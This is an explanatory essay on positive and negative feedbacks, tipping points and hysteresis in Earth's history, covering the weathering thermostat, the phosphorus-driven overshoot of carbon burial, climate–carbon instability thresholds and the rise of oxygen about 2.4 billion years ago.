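# Runaway events in Earth history and what they show about self-correcting systems

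## What does it mean for a planet to regulate itself?

Life has existed on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years. As far as anyone can tell, it has survived a permanent change in the chemistry of the air, ice that reached the tropics and stayed for millions of years, and five extinctions that each eliminated most animal species in a geologically short time.

It is tempting to conclude that complex systems right themselves. People draw that conclusion about ecosystems and markets, and some now draw it about civilization's capacity to absorb transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether Earth's history supports the conclusion depends partly on what happened and partly on what anyone means by "right themselves". The main events, in billions (Ga) and millions (Ma) of years ago, are these:

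- **About 2.4 Ga:** oxygen, until then a trace gas, begins to build up in the air.
- **About 2.4 to 2.2 Ga:** a series of ice ages, at least one of which may have reached the tropics.
- **About 717 to 660 Ma:** the Sturtian glaciation, a "snowball" episode in which ice covers most or all of the ocean.
- **Ending about 635 Ma:** the Marinoan glaciation, a second and shorter snowball.
- **About 445 Ma:** the end-Ordovician extinction, in the seas, during a brief ice age.
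- **About 372 Ma:** the Late Devonian extinction, which ruins the great reefs of the time.
- **About 252 Ma:** the end-Permian extinction, the largest of the five, during huge eruptions in Siberia.
- **About 201 Ma:** the end-Triassic extinction, again during huge eruptions.
- **66 Ma:** the end-Cretaceous extinction, after an asteroid strike.

By the usual estimates, each of the five mass extinctions removed roughly three-quarters of species or more. Runaway events did not all end the same way. The ice melted, the oxygen stayed, and extinct species did not come back, though others eventually took their places. Calling all of these outcomes "recovery" hides the differences between them, so we first need more precise terms.

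### A boat in a crosswind

Wind on the side of a small open boat is a *forcing*, a push on a system from outside the feedbacks under study. For a planet, the forcing might be a volcanic release of carbon dioxide or a change in the Sun.

When a boat leans to one side, that side of the hull sinks deeper and the water pushes up harder on it, which turns the boat back towards upright. This is *negative feedback*, a response that opposes a change and so tends to restore the earlier state. If there is loose water in the bottom of the boat, it runs to the low side and its weight tips the boat further. This is *positive feedback*, a response that adds to a change. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, since the positive feedback is the one that can capsize the boat.

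In an even wind the boat settles at an angle where all these pushes balance, called a *steady state*. If a gust tips the boat a few degrees further and then passes, the boat returns to that angle, so the steady state is stable. The hull's ability to right itself increases with the angle of heel up to a point, then decreases until it reaches zero. *Safety practices related to small fishing vessel stability*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), calls the angle where it reaches zero the point of vanishing stability. The boat can still recover one degree short of this *threshold*, but one degree past it the boat capsizes, even if the wind blows no harder.

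The capsize is a *runaway*, a change that feeds itself until some other process stops it, usually in a different state. The boat ends up upside down, and most open boats float steadily that way. The boat is *bistable* because it has two stable states under the same wind and sea. It also has *hysteresis*, which means that undoing the cause of a shift does not undo the shift until conditions pass a second, different threshold. When the wind drops, the boat stays capsized until someone hauls it upright.

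Ice sheets can behave in the same way. *Key concepts*, a glossary-like part of the 2023 Global Tipping Points report by Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, describes how Greenland's ice sheet loses height as it melts, which puts its surface in warmer air and makes it melt faster. If the ice sheet disappeared, it would regrow only in a climate colder than the preindustrial one.

### How strong a feedback has to be

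A boat with a cupful of water in the bottom has a positive feedback and is in no danger whatever. People often assume that positive feedback means runaway, and it doesn't. What matters is the *gain*, G: the share of the total response that feedback adds back in as further response. The total is therefore the initial response (what the push would do with no feedback) plus G times the total, and rearranging gives

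$$\text{response} = \frac{\text{initial response}}{1 - G}$$

*Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) derives this formula for the climate, but uses *f* for the quantity called G here and "gain" for the whole amplification. The formula needs a baseline that defines "no feedback". Climate scientists usually use a bare planet that radiates more heat as it warms. For the boat, the baseline is the bare hull with its buoyancy included.

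Suppose a breeze would heel that bare hull by 2 degrees. If the crew lean out to windward as the boat tips, they might supply a gain of −1, which reduces the heel to 2/(1 + 1), or 1 degree. Loose water with a gain of 0.5 increases it to 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4 degrees, and enough loose water for a gain of 0.9 increases it to 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 degrees. For the real climate, Roe puts the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 1.2 to 1.3°C without feedbacks, and uses an average gain of 0.65 as typical of climate models. With that gain, 1.2°C becomes about 3.4°C, so the feedbacks amplify the warming considerably without causing a runaway.

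The response rises more steeply as the gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.5 doubles the response, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five. Feedbacks combine by adding their gains, not their amplifications. In one of Roe's examples, one feedback would multiply the response by 1.5 on its own and another would double it. Their gains of 1/3 and 1/2 add up to 5/6, so together they multiply the response by six. A further feedback with a gain of 1/6, which on its own would increase the response by only 20 per cent, would bring the total gain to exactly 1.

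When the gain G equals 1, the formula divides by zero. Above 1, its results make no sense. With G = 2, for example, a breeze from the left would tip the boat to the left. The formula applies only if the system settles, and a linear system cannot settle when each round of feedback is at least as large as the one before. Real systems do not go to infinity, so something the formula leaves out must limit the change. Usually the gain changes as the system moves. Loose water can run only as far as the low side of the boat. Ice can spread only as far as the equator, after which more cooling cannot make the planet whiter.

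Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, work out what this does to the mathematics. Write *x* for the response, measured in multiples of the initial response. The linear formula is then (1 − G)*x* = 1. They keep the next term as well:

$$(1 - G)\,x + a x^2 = 1$$

where *a* reflects how the balance bends as the system moves. Put *a* = 0.01, purely for illustration. At G = 0.5 the extra term hardly matters, and the response is 1.93 in place of 2. At G = 0.9 it is about 6.2 in place of 10. At G = 1, where the linear formula breaks down, it is 10.

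If the push is reversed, so that the right-hand side is −1, the response at G = 0.5 is about −2.1, but at G = 0.9 the equation has no solution. There is no steady state near the old one, so the system keeps moving until it reaches a distant one. A system can therefore be safe against a push in one direction and close to a runaway in the other, and small past responses to the first kind of push are poor evidence about the second.

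Researchers still disagree about what this algebra implies for the climate. Roe and Marcia Baker argued in 2007 that, because of the 1/(1 − G) shape, modest uncertainty about feedbacks leaves a long tail of very large possible warming. They also calculated that the bending is too slight to change this. Zaliapin and Ghil answer that this calculation was itself effectively linear. The dispute turns on how large *a* is for the actual climate, which an illustrative value of 0.01 can't settle. Neither side thinks the response really becomes infinite.

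### The frozen state next door

Zaliapin and Ghil also use a one-equation model of Earth's temperature to locate the distant steady state. In the model, the planet absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, and as it cools, ice makes it more reflective. With today's sunlight, the model has two stable climates, roughly the present one and a deep freeze. An unstable balance point lies between them, about 10°C below the present temperature, and is the equivalent of the boat's point of vanishing stability.

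If the model's Sun dims slowly, the climate cools gradually until sunlight falls to about 90 per cent of its present strength. At that point the warm state no longer exists, and the temperature drops abruptly until the planet is frozen. The planet stays frozen even when sunlight returns to full strength. It thaws only when sunlight reaches about 185 per cent of its present strength, and the temperature then jumps to about 350 K (77°C), far above its original level.

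The simple model's exact figures are not very reliable, because it uses sunlight to stand in for everything that affects the heat balance. Earth left its snowball states through volcanic carbon dioxide rather than stronger sunlight. An early three-dimensional climate model also suggests that the cold threshold may lie within 5 per cent of present sunlight, closer than in the simple model. But models with very different levels of detail share the same basic shape. If the ice responds gradually enough to temperature, the second stable state disappears and the model cools and warms smoothly. Whether such a system can flip depends on how steep its feedbacks are, so knowing that it is complex does not help much.

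### Three things "self-correction" can mean

Designers shape a self-righting lifeboat so that it is stable only when upright, which removes the second stable state and the hysteresis with it. In January 1939 the lifeboat at St Ives in Cornwall put out in a gale with eight men aboard. According to the RNLI, the charity that runs Britain's lifeboats, it capsized and righted itself in a few seconds, and by then four men were missing. It capsized and righted itself twice more, and by the RNLI's account only one man was left alive after the third capsize.

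The mechanism worked perfectly three times in a row. Whether the boat "corrected itself" depends on which of these one is asking about:

- **Return:** the old state comes back.
- **Persistence:** some life continues.
- **Incumbent survival:** those living before the event come through it.

The St Ives boat passed the test of return, passed persistence by one man, and failed seven of its eight incumbents.

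Events in Earth's history can also meet some of these tests and fail others. Life persisted after oxygen rose, but the atmosphere never returned to its earlier state. The skies cleared after the asteroid strike of 66 Ma, but birds were the only incumbent dinosaurs to survive. Incumbents can also survive a change that never reverses. Microbes that oxygen poisons still live in mud and in animal guts, and they descend from microbes that lived before oxygen rose.

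Specialists use some words, such as "resilience", for more than one of these meanings. Lenton and colleagues note that researchers who quantify tipping points often define resilience as the speed of return to a stable state, while other writers use it to mean a capacity to persist, adapt or transform. A forest that burns and becomes a thriving grassland is resilient in the second sense but not the first.

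"Habitable" can also mean different things. *Life on Earth is hard to spot* (Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour) distinguishes conditions in which Life can persist from conditions in which human beings can, using "Life" with a capital L for all the descendants of the last common ancestor. The first standard is used in the Gaia hypothesis, the claim that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the planet habitable. The second guided the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, a large research effort on global change. By the first standard, Earth has stayed habitable through every event in the timeline, even though it became uninhabitable for some groups, such as the trilobites, which died out at 252 Ma. Peter Ward's rival Medea hypothesis, on which life tends to make the planet less habitable for itself, must also be consistent with life as a whole having lasted this long.

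The long record of life on Earth shows that life persisted, but not that conditions returned to their earlier state after a disturbance. Evidence of that return has to come from the chemistry and climate of each event. The record is even weaker evidence that any particular group was safe, so life's survival does not imply that humans would survive.

### Corrections take time

A feedback can act in the right direction but too late. Boatmen call a boat "tender" if it heels easily and, as FAO describes it, is slow to come upright again. Roe shows a similar link in a simple system, where the size of the response and the time needed to settle are both divided by 1 − G, with G being the feedback gain. At a gain of 0.9, a disturbance has ten times the effect it would have without feedback, and the system takes ten times as long to recover. Researchers therefore watch for slowing recovery from small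 disturbances as a warning that a threshold may be near.

The outcome depends on how fast the correction is relative to the disturbance. If a correction removes a tenth of any displacement each year and a disturbance adds one unit a year, the displacement grows until the two rates match, at ten units. A system with a threshold at eight units would cross it. If the disturbance were half as fast, the displacement would stop at five units, and the same feedback would look like proof that the system corrects itself. Lenton and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid whose controllers switch on power stations as demand rises. If demand rises faster than the controllers expect, the grid can black out, even though a slower rise to the same level would not cause a blackout.

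Turyshev (2026), in *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence*, includes such a condition in a framework for judging whether other planets could keep a biosphere. The framework requires living communities to adjust much faster than the planet's main stores of heat and chemicals, and those stores to respond at least about as fast as the outside forcing changes. This proposed requirement has not been tested on a second inhabited planet, but it rightly compares how fast a planet responds with how fast the forcing changes.

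Some disturbances on Earth happen much faster than the feedbacks that could correct them. In a warmer climate, silicate rocks remove carbon dioxide from the air faster. This feedback, called the weathering thermostat, works over hundreds of thousands of years, which is fast enough to keep up with a Sun that brightens over billions. But the dust and soot from an asteroid strike can darken the sky, kill the plankton and settle before weathering has any noticeable effect.

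## How does rock weathering steady the climate, and when does it overshoot?

The weathering thermostat is the strongest candidate for a self-correcting process on Earth. After a disturbance, it tends to bring the climate back towards where it was, which is return in the strict sense, by moving carbon between the air, the rocks and the sea floor.

### Where the carbon goes

Volcanoes release carbon dioxide into the air. Rain absorbs some of it and becomes weakly acidic, and the acid slowly dissolves silicate rocks such as granite and basalt. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, write the reaction with one calcium silicate standing in for a messy mixture of minerals:

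$$\mathrm{CaSiO_3 + H_2O + 2\,CO_2 \rightarrow Ca^{2+} + 2\,HCO_3^- + SiO_2}$$

Rivers carry the calcium and bicarbonate (HCO₃⁻) to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate, the material of seashells and limestone:

$$\mathrm{Ca^{2+} + 2\,HCO_3^- \rightarrow CaCO_3 + H_2O + CO_2}$$

Dissolving the rock uses two molecules of carbon dioxide and forming the carbonate releases one, so the net effect is to take one molecule out of the air. Some of the carbonate settles on the sea floor. Over many millions of years, moving plates carry part of it down into the mantle, where heat drives the carbon dioxide out again:

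$$\mathrm{CaCO_3 + SiO_2 \rightarrow CaSiO_3 + CO_2}$$

Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air, completing the cycle. Limestone on land also dissolves in rain, and faster than granite does, but this has no lasting effect on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air because the gas it uses is released when the carbonate forms again in the sea.

Most of the studies that Coy and colleagues cite put the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide at only about 7.5 trillion moles a year, or 0.09 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning fossil fuels currently releases roughly a hundred times as much. At the volcanic rate, supplying the 41,000 billion tonnes of carbon dissolved in the ocean would take about 450,000 years.

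### A thermostat with no set temperature

In 1981 the atmospheric scientists James Walker, Paul Hays and James Kasting proposed that this cycle contains a negative feedback. In the form that Coy and colleagues give, their equation for the rate of silicate weathering, *W*, is

$$W = k\,q\,e^{(T - T_0)/17.7}\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{0.3}$$

*T* is the average temperature in degrees Celsius, *P* is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and *q* is the runoff, the water that drains off the land. *T*₀ and *P*₀ are reference values, usually 12°C and the preindustrial 280 parts per million (ppm). *k* accounts for all the other factors that matter, such as how much fresh rock is exposed.

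When a burst of eruptions adds carbon dioxide to the air, the planet warms, more rain falls and rocks dissolve faster. Weathering then removes more carbon than volcanoes supply, so carbon dioxide falls until the two rates match again. In a cold spell, weathering slows and carbon dioxide builds up until the rates match.

The climate settles at whatever temperature makes weathering equal the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide, so a permanent change in the supply permanently changes the temperature. Coy and colleagues calculate that in the 1981 model, weathering speeds up by about 15 per cent for each degree of warming. At that rate, if volcanoes permanently released 20 per cent more carbon dioxide, the planet would need to warm by about 1.3°C to restore the balance. A 2023 estimate by Susan Brantley and coworkers, based largely on laboratory measurements of how fast minerals dissolve, is only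 3.2 per cent per degree, which would require nearly 6°C of warming. The feedback stops the warming in both cases, but many species that could survive 1.3°C of warming would not survive 6°C.

### The puzzle of the young Sun

Stars like the Sun brighten as they age. When Earth formed, the Sun gave about 70 per cent of its present light, and it did not reach 90 per cent until roughly 1.3 billion years ago. In Zaliapin and Ghil's one-equation climate model, Earth freezes over at about 90 per cent of present sunlight. By that estimate, Earth should have been frozen for most of its existence, yet it has had liquid water at the surface for almost all of that time.

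The weathering thermostat could explain how Earth's temperature stayed within bounds as the Sun brightened. On a cold planet, little rain falls and rocks dissolve slowly, so weathering removes little carbon dioxide from the air while volcanoes keep adding it. The gas builds up until its greenhouse effect warms the planet enough for weathering to remove it as fast as volcanoes add it. As the Sun brightened, this balance shifted towards less carbon dioxide, which limited the warming.

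Sunlight also increases very slowly, by a little under 1 per cent in 100 million years, or about 0.002 per cent in 200,000 years. Carbon dioxide's share of the early warmth is less certain, because methane and other greenhouse gases may have contributed.

### How long the correction takes

Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, cite models in which weathering has a relaxation time of about 200,000 to 400,000 years. If the relaxation time is τ, the share of an excess that remains after a time *t* is

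$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

and weathering has removed the rest:

| Time elapsed | Share removed if τ = 200,000 years | Share removed if τ = 400,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 years | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 200,000 years | 63% | 39% |
| 1 million years | 99% | 92% |

If the air held an extra 100 ppm of carbon dioxide, weathering would remove 0.05 ppm of it in a century, even at the faster of these rates.

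Other processes act sooner than weathering. Seawater and land plants start absorbing extra carbon dioxide immediately, and ocean currents mix heat and carbon into the deep sea over a few thousand years. The sea floor responds over roughly 5,000 to 50,000 years. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic and uses up its carbonate ions, so less carbonate stays buried. The carbonate that dissolves restores the ions, which lets the sea absorb more carbon dioxide. Arnscheidt and Rothman describe this correction as partial. It has been relatively fast only for about 200 million years, since plankton with carbonate shells spread through the open ocean.

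These faster processes mostly move carbon from the air into the sea or into plants and soil. But some fast responses, such as changes in ice sheets and vegetation, probably amplify temperature changes over thousands of years.

### Does the thermostat work on the real Earth?

Before 2022, the evidence that weathering responds strongly enough to steady Earth's climate was mostly indirect. Ice cores and ocean chemistry indicated that the carbon entering and leaving the air and sea had usually balanced to within a few per cent. More evidence came from the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, when a large release of carbon warmed the planet. Afterwards, carbonate survived on deeper parts of the sea floor than before, as expected if faster weathering had washed extra calcium and bicarbonate into the sea. But the burial of dead plankton may also have contributed to the recovery.

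Arnscheidt and Rothman looked for the feedback in the ordinary ups and downs of temperature. Imagine someone who takes one step a year, left or right at random. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the time, so after 100 times as long the walker is about 10 times as far away. Now tie the walker to a post with elastic. Over short periods the elastic hardly matters, but over long ones it stops the distance from growing. In their equation for temperature,

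$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\frac{T}{\tau} + a\,\eta(t)$$

the last term supplies the random steps and −*T*/τ is the elastic. (*T* is now the departure from the balance temperature.) A record of past temperatures should therefore reveal the timescales on which something was pulling the climate back.

They used five such records. Four came from oxygen isotopes in the shells of foraminifera, single-celled organisms that live on the sea floor, and one came from Antarctic ice. The longest reach back about 66 million years. For intervals of every length from hundreds of years to tens of millions, they compared the average temperature in the first half with the average in the second.

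On timescales shorter than about 4,000 years, the typical difference grew as it would in a random walk. Between about 4,000 and 400,000 years, it hardly grew at all, although in a random walk it would have grown tenfold over that hundredfold increase in timescale. The records of the last few million years differ in having a peak at around 30,000 years, which Arnscheidt and Rothman attribute to the regular growth and retreat of ice sheets.

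This is good evidence that something stabilised the climate over those timescales, and it is stronger than evidence from a single recovery because it draws on the whole record. But it cannot show which mechanism was responsible. Weathering acts at about the right speed to explain the longer timescales, while ocean mixing and sea-floor carbonate are more likely to explain the shorter ones. The record also covers only about the last 1.5 per cent of Earth's history, when there were always land plants, shell-building plankton and plenty of oxygen.

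Beyond 400,000 years, the differences grew like a random walk again. Weathering still pulls the temperature towards a balance point over these longer periods, but Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that the balance point itself moves. When colliding continents push up fresh rock, or land plants evolve that break rock down faster, the *k* in the weathering equation increases. Weathering then removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes emit it, until the climate has cooled to a new balance. They found no sign of anything that pulls the balance point back. Some unknown positive feedback could also produce the growth, though they know of no obvious candidate.

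Weathering steadies the climate over hundreds of thousands of years, but over millions of years it can itself drive climate change. Arnscheidt told MIT News in 2022 that "pure luck likely also played a role" in keeping Earth habitable.

### When warming no longer speeds up weathering

Weathering needs a supply of fresh rock to steady the climate. Rain gradually leaches the reactive minerals out of old soil, and once most of them are gone, warmth and rain cause little further weathering. Coy and colleagues simulated lifeless planets on which collisions between continents were the only source of new minerals. These planets either became too hot for complex life or had extreme swings in temperature, so the researchers conclude that a stable planet probably also needs other sources, such as glaciers grinding up rock or weathering on the sea floor.

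The weathering feedback also needs rain to increase with warmth. Graham and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Carbon cycle instability for high-CO2 exoplanets*, found that this can fail on dimly lit planets with abundant carbon dioxide. In their climate simulations, adding more of the gas warmed such planets but reduced evaporation and rainfall. Weathering then slows as the planet warms, even with the same rocks and chemistry as on Earth, and the negative feedback becomes a positive one. Carbon dioxide may accumulate without limit, or fall until the planet is cold and possibly frozen. Present-day Earth is nowhere near those conditions.

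### How a correction can go too far

The climate cannot overshoot under the weathering equation alone, because the extra removal of carbon dioxide shrinks with the excess and reaches zero when the excess does. An overshoot happens only if the extra removal continues after the excess is gone.

Hülse and Ridgwell (2025), in *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate*, found such a case. It involves organic carbon, the carbon in the remains of living things, and it starts with phosphorus, a nutrient that marine plankton need. Bernstein (2025), in *Carbon cycle flaw can plunge Earth into an ice age*, a news release from the University of California, Riverside, describes the sequence:

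1. A release of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and more phosphorus washes off the land into the sea.
2. Plankton multiply, taking up carbon dioxide as they grow. When they die, some of them sink and carry carbon to the sea floor.
3. Their decay uses up oxygen in the water. Warm water also holds less oxygen to begin with.
4. Where oxygen is low, the sediment keeps the carbon but releases much of the phosphorus back into the water.
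5. The recycled phosphorus feeds more plankton, which use up more oxygen, which releases more phosphorus.

Burying carbon is a negative feedback overall, because it cools a planet that has warmed. But steps 3 to 5 form a positive feedback within it, which can keep the sea rich in phosphorus after the planet has cooled. Ridgwell described the system as a thermostat with a "supercharger" in an interview for Live Science's *Hidden, supercharged 'thermostat' may cause Earth to overcorrect for climate change*.

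Two equations are enough to show why a leftover stock of nutrients matters. They are a cartoon, far simpler than anything Hülse and Ridgwell used. Let *c* be the excess carbon dioxide, *p* the extra phosphorus in the sea, and *k* the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water for good (not the *k* of the weathering equation). Choose units so that the other rates equal 1:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -p \qquad\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = c - kp$$

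In each case, *c* starts at 1 with no extra phosphorus. If *k* = 2, the excess falls to zero and stays there. If *k* = 1, extra phosphorus is still in the water when the excess reaches zero, so removal continues until *c* is about −0.16. If *k* = 0.5, *c* falls to about −0.44, an overshoot nearly half the size of the original disturbance. Low oxygen acts like a small *k* because phosphorus that would have stayed in the mud returns to the water.

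### What the full model produced

Hülse's doctoral research had indicated that large amounts of organic carbon reached the sea floor after past episodes of volcanism and warming. Hülse and Ridgwell had been working on separate parts of the problem, and they combined their work in one model of the climate and carbon cycle. According to The Watchers' *Study shows Earth's carbon thermostat can overshoot, triggering ice ages* (2025), the model simulates ocean circulation, silicate weathering, the supply and recycling of phosphorus, and the burial of organic carbon. It also includes the carbon dioxide released when old organic matter in rocks weathers. They then added a massive pulse of carbon dioxide and followed the simulated climate for up to a million years.

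In some runs the temperature fell to more than 6°C below its starting point. According to The Watchers, the overcooling lasted 100,000 to 500,000 years. "We 100% were not expecting this result," Ridgwell told Courthouse News (*Scientists predict another ice age due to Earth's carbon cycle*, 2025). In the most extreme case, a mild climate like today's ended up colder than the last ice age. Ridgwell considers this case relevant to earlier periods of Earth's history.

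The size of the overshoot depends on how much carbon initially goes into organic matter rather than limestone, and on the state of the phosphorus cycle. It also depends on oxygen, and is largest when the ocean has an intermediate amount. This fits the mechanism, since phosphorus stays in the sediment in well-oxygenated water, and warming changes little in an ocean that has already lost its oxygen.

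Today's air contains much more oxygen than the air of the distant past, so the authors expect any overshoot after human emissions to be mild. They told Live Science that organic carbon burial could remove those emissions within 100,000 years, whereas weathering alone would take 500,000 to 1 million. This faster removal might bring forward an ice age that human emissions would otherwise delay. Hülse said the eventual cooling would offer no protection from global warming over the next 100 or even 1,000 years.

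Some geological evidence supports the mechanism. Ridgwell points out that sediments from past warm events contain a lot of organic carbon and very little phosphorus, which suggests that the phosphorus went back into the sea. Chemical evidence from about 94 million years ago, when large parts of the ocean lost their oxygen, also suggests that the climate recovered faster than weathering alone can explain. But Ridgwell says that scientists don't fully understand exactly how sediments release the phosphorus, which is the step that makes the correction overshoot. Other groups still need to check whether their own models also overshoot.

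The temperature record that Arnscheidt and Rothman analysed does not settle the matter. Organic carbon burial works within the same range of timescales as weathering, so it could have contributed to the stabilisation they found. The lack of a huge overshoot in the last 66 million years is also only weak evidence against the idea, because oxygen was plentiful throughout.

In an earlier version of their abstract, Hülse and Ridgwell proposed the overshoot as a new explanation for the snowball glaciations. In the published version, they say more cautiously that it may help explain the timing of past ice ages. If an overshoot tipped the planet into its frozen stable state, the ice would remain even after the phosphorus was gone. Hülse argues that silicate weathering alone is too smooth to push the climate that far. This is true when weathering acts as a feedback, but it can also act as a forcing,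 because a large new supply of fresh rock could draw down enough carbon dioxide to freeze most of the planet.

### An instability too fast for weathering

Weathering removes only about 2.5 per cent of excess carbon over 5,000 years, so it could not stop a runaway that developed in that time. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2025) asked whether living things and the ocean could produce such a runaway in *Conditions for instability in the climate–carbon cycle system*, using a model that left out rock weathering.

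Clarke and colleagues studied a positive feedback in the soil. Microbes release carbon dioxide as they break down dead plant matter, and they work faster when it is warmer. The researchers assumed that this release doubles with every 10°C of warming on land. The extra carbon dioxide warms the planet further. Two negative feedbacks oppose this one. When the air contains more carbon dioxide, the sea absorbs more of it and plants grow faster (carbon dioxide fertilisation).

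Whether the climate stays stable depends largely on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple model with two layers of ocean and a single store of carbon on land became unstable above a sensitivity of 10.9°C. A second test used a detailed simulation of the world's land surface, adding 2 ppm of carbon dioxide and running for 5,000 years at each of 13 sensitivities. The threshold was again 10.9°C, give or take 0.6°C.

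The likely range for the real climate's sensitivity is 2.6 to 3.9°C. In Roe's formula, a sensitivity of 10.9°C would require a gain of about 0.89 from the physical feedbacks, compared with 0.65 in typical climate models. So the conditions are hard to meet, at least if the other assumptions hold. Even if they were met, carbon dioxide would not rise forever. At a sensitivity of 12°C, soil in the simple model loses carbon until too little is left to sustain the loss. Plants, growing faster in the carbon-rich air, then rebuild the soil's carbon, and the cycle starts again.

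If plants do not respond to extra carbon dioxide, for example because they lack nitrogen, the threshold drops to just below 6°C, about the highest sensitivity among recent climate models. It is lower still when the air contains little carbon dioxide. At the 190 ppm of the last ice age, and again with no plant response, it is about 4.5°C. One reason is that warming depends on the proportional change in carbon dioxide, so a given amount released from the soil causes more warming when the air contains less to begin with. By the same reasoning, human emissions make this particular instability less likely.

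The climate and carbon cycle appear to have been stable, so Clarke and colleagues consider implausible any combination of high sensitivity and weak fertilisation that would have made them unstable. Their detailed simulations were too short to show whether carbon dioxide would have run away above the threshold, or whether the rise was the start of a slow oscillation that would eventually have died out.

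## Why did oxygen rise about 2.4 billion years ago, and what became of the life already there?

The weathering thermostat tends to bring the climate back after a disturbance, but no process permanently reversed the rise of oxygen. Earth's air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event, and has stayed above its earlier level for roughly the last 2.2 billion years.

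Geologists express ancient oxygen levels as a fraction of the present atmospheric level (PAL). Oxygen now makes up 21 per cent of the air, so 0.01 PAL is about 0.2 per cent.

### How sulfur dates the event

Sulfur atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. Most natural processes that change the proportion of sulfur-34 change the proportion of sulfur-33 by about half as much, because sulfur-34 is two units heavier than ordinary sulfur-32 and sulfur-33 is only one unit heavier. Many sediments older than about 2.4 billion years do not fit this pattern, while later ones generally do.

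This rule-breaking is called *mass-independent fractionation*, and it comes from air without oxygen. In such air, ultraviolet light breaks up volcanic sulfur gases in ways that do not depend simply on weight. The products reach the ground in different forms, including particles of pure sulfur, so their odd proportions end up in different minerals. If the air contains oxygen, nearly all the sulfur turns into sulfate, so the products mix together again and their odd proportions cancel out.

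An early model put the oxygen limit for preserving the sulfur signal at about 10⁻⁵ of the present atmospheric level, and a later one put it at about 10⁻⁶. The signal's loss therefore shows that oxygen passed roughly a millionth of today's level, but not how much further it rose. Even so, according to *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, these sulfur measurements largely ended a long dispute about when oxygen appeared.

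Other rocks changed at about the same time, and *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) lists several examples. Before the event, rivers laid down grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that oxygen destroys. Afterwards, those grains disappeared from river sandstones, and rust-red sediments appeared on land. Iron formations, thick deposits of iron from seawater, became uncommon.

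### Where the first oxygen went

Cyanobacteria, sometimes called blue-green algae, release oxygen when they use sunlight to build sugar from water and carbon dioxide. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* places the first oxygen-making cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. If the earlier date is right, they made oxygen for more than half a billion years before it built up in the air.

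The early Earth had plenty of material to use up oxygen. The sea was full of dissolved iron, which rusts. Volcanoes gave off hydrogen and hydrogen sulfide, and microbes feeding on dead matter gave off methane, all of which react with oxygen. Oxygen could last only close to where cyanobacteria made it, for example inside bacterial mats. In an account from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the biologist Luo Haiwei estimates that most of these "oxygen oases" were between millimetres and metres across.

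Many explanations of the delay depend on the balance between oxygen supply and consumption, as *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* describes. As long as the fast-acting sinks can take up all the oxygen that life supplies, the air stays almost free of it. Over hundreds of millions of years, the balance slowly shifted towards supply. Sunlight split hydrogen from methane high in the atmosphere, and some of the hydrogen escaped to space. It could no longer recombine with oxygen, so its loss left the Earth slightly more oxidised. Burying organic carbon had a similar effect, and volcanic gases may also have become less reactive.

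The length of the delay is uncertain, and a few researchers doubt that there was one. Fossil molecules from 2.7-billion-year-old rocks, once taken as proof that cyanobacteria already existed, turned out to be contamination from younger rocks, as Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*. Chemical traces of brief "whiffs" of oxygen before the event are also disputed, because oxygen could have altered those sediments later. L. M. Ward, Joseph Kirschvink and Woodward Fischer calculated in 2016 that photosynthesis at modern rates would have overwhelmed the sinks in about 100,000 years, which suggests that cyanobacteria arose shortly before the event.

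That calculation depends on cyanobacteria being abundant from the start. Olejarz and colleagues think this is unlikely, because other photosynthetic bacteria usually outcompete cyanobacteria in sunlit, oxygen-free waters today.

### Two stable atmospheres

Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006), in *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, explain how oxygen could stay scarce for so long and then rise quickly. Their model begins with what early life did to the air. Photosynthesis makes organic matter, written here as CH₂O, and oxygen:

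$$\mathrm{CO_2 + H_2O \rightarrow CH_2O + O_2}$$

Where there is no oxygen, microbes break dead organic matter down into methane:

$$\mathrm{2\,CH_2O \rightarrow CH_4 + CO_2}$$

Doubling the first reaction and adding the second gives the overall effect:

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + 2\,H_2O \rightarrow CH_4 + 2\,O_2}$$

Life therefore releases one molecule of methane for every two of oxygen, the same ratio in which the two gases destroy each other. However fast cyanobacteria produced oxygen, it entered the air with enough methane to remove all of it. The amount of oxygen in the air at any moment depended on how quickly the two gases reacted.

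In a steady state, the oxygen entering the air must equal the oxygen that methane removes. Goldblatt and colleagues write this, in simplified form, as

$$\Omega N = \Psi \left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^{0.7}$$

*N* is the oxygen that photosynthesis supplies beyond what the photosynthesisers use themselves, and Ω is the share of it that other microbes leave unused. On the right, *r* is the supply of iron and other oxygen-consuming material from rocks and the Earth's interior, and *s* measures how readily hydrogen escapes to space. *r*/*s* is the amount of methane in the air at which hydrogen escape balances the supply *r*. Ψ measures how readily methane reacts at a given level of oxygen.

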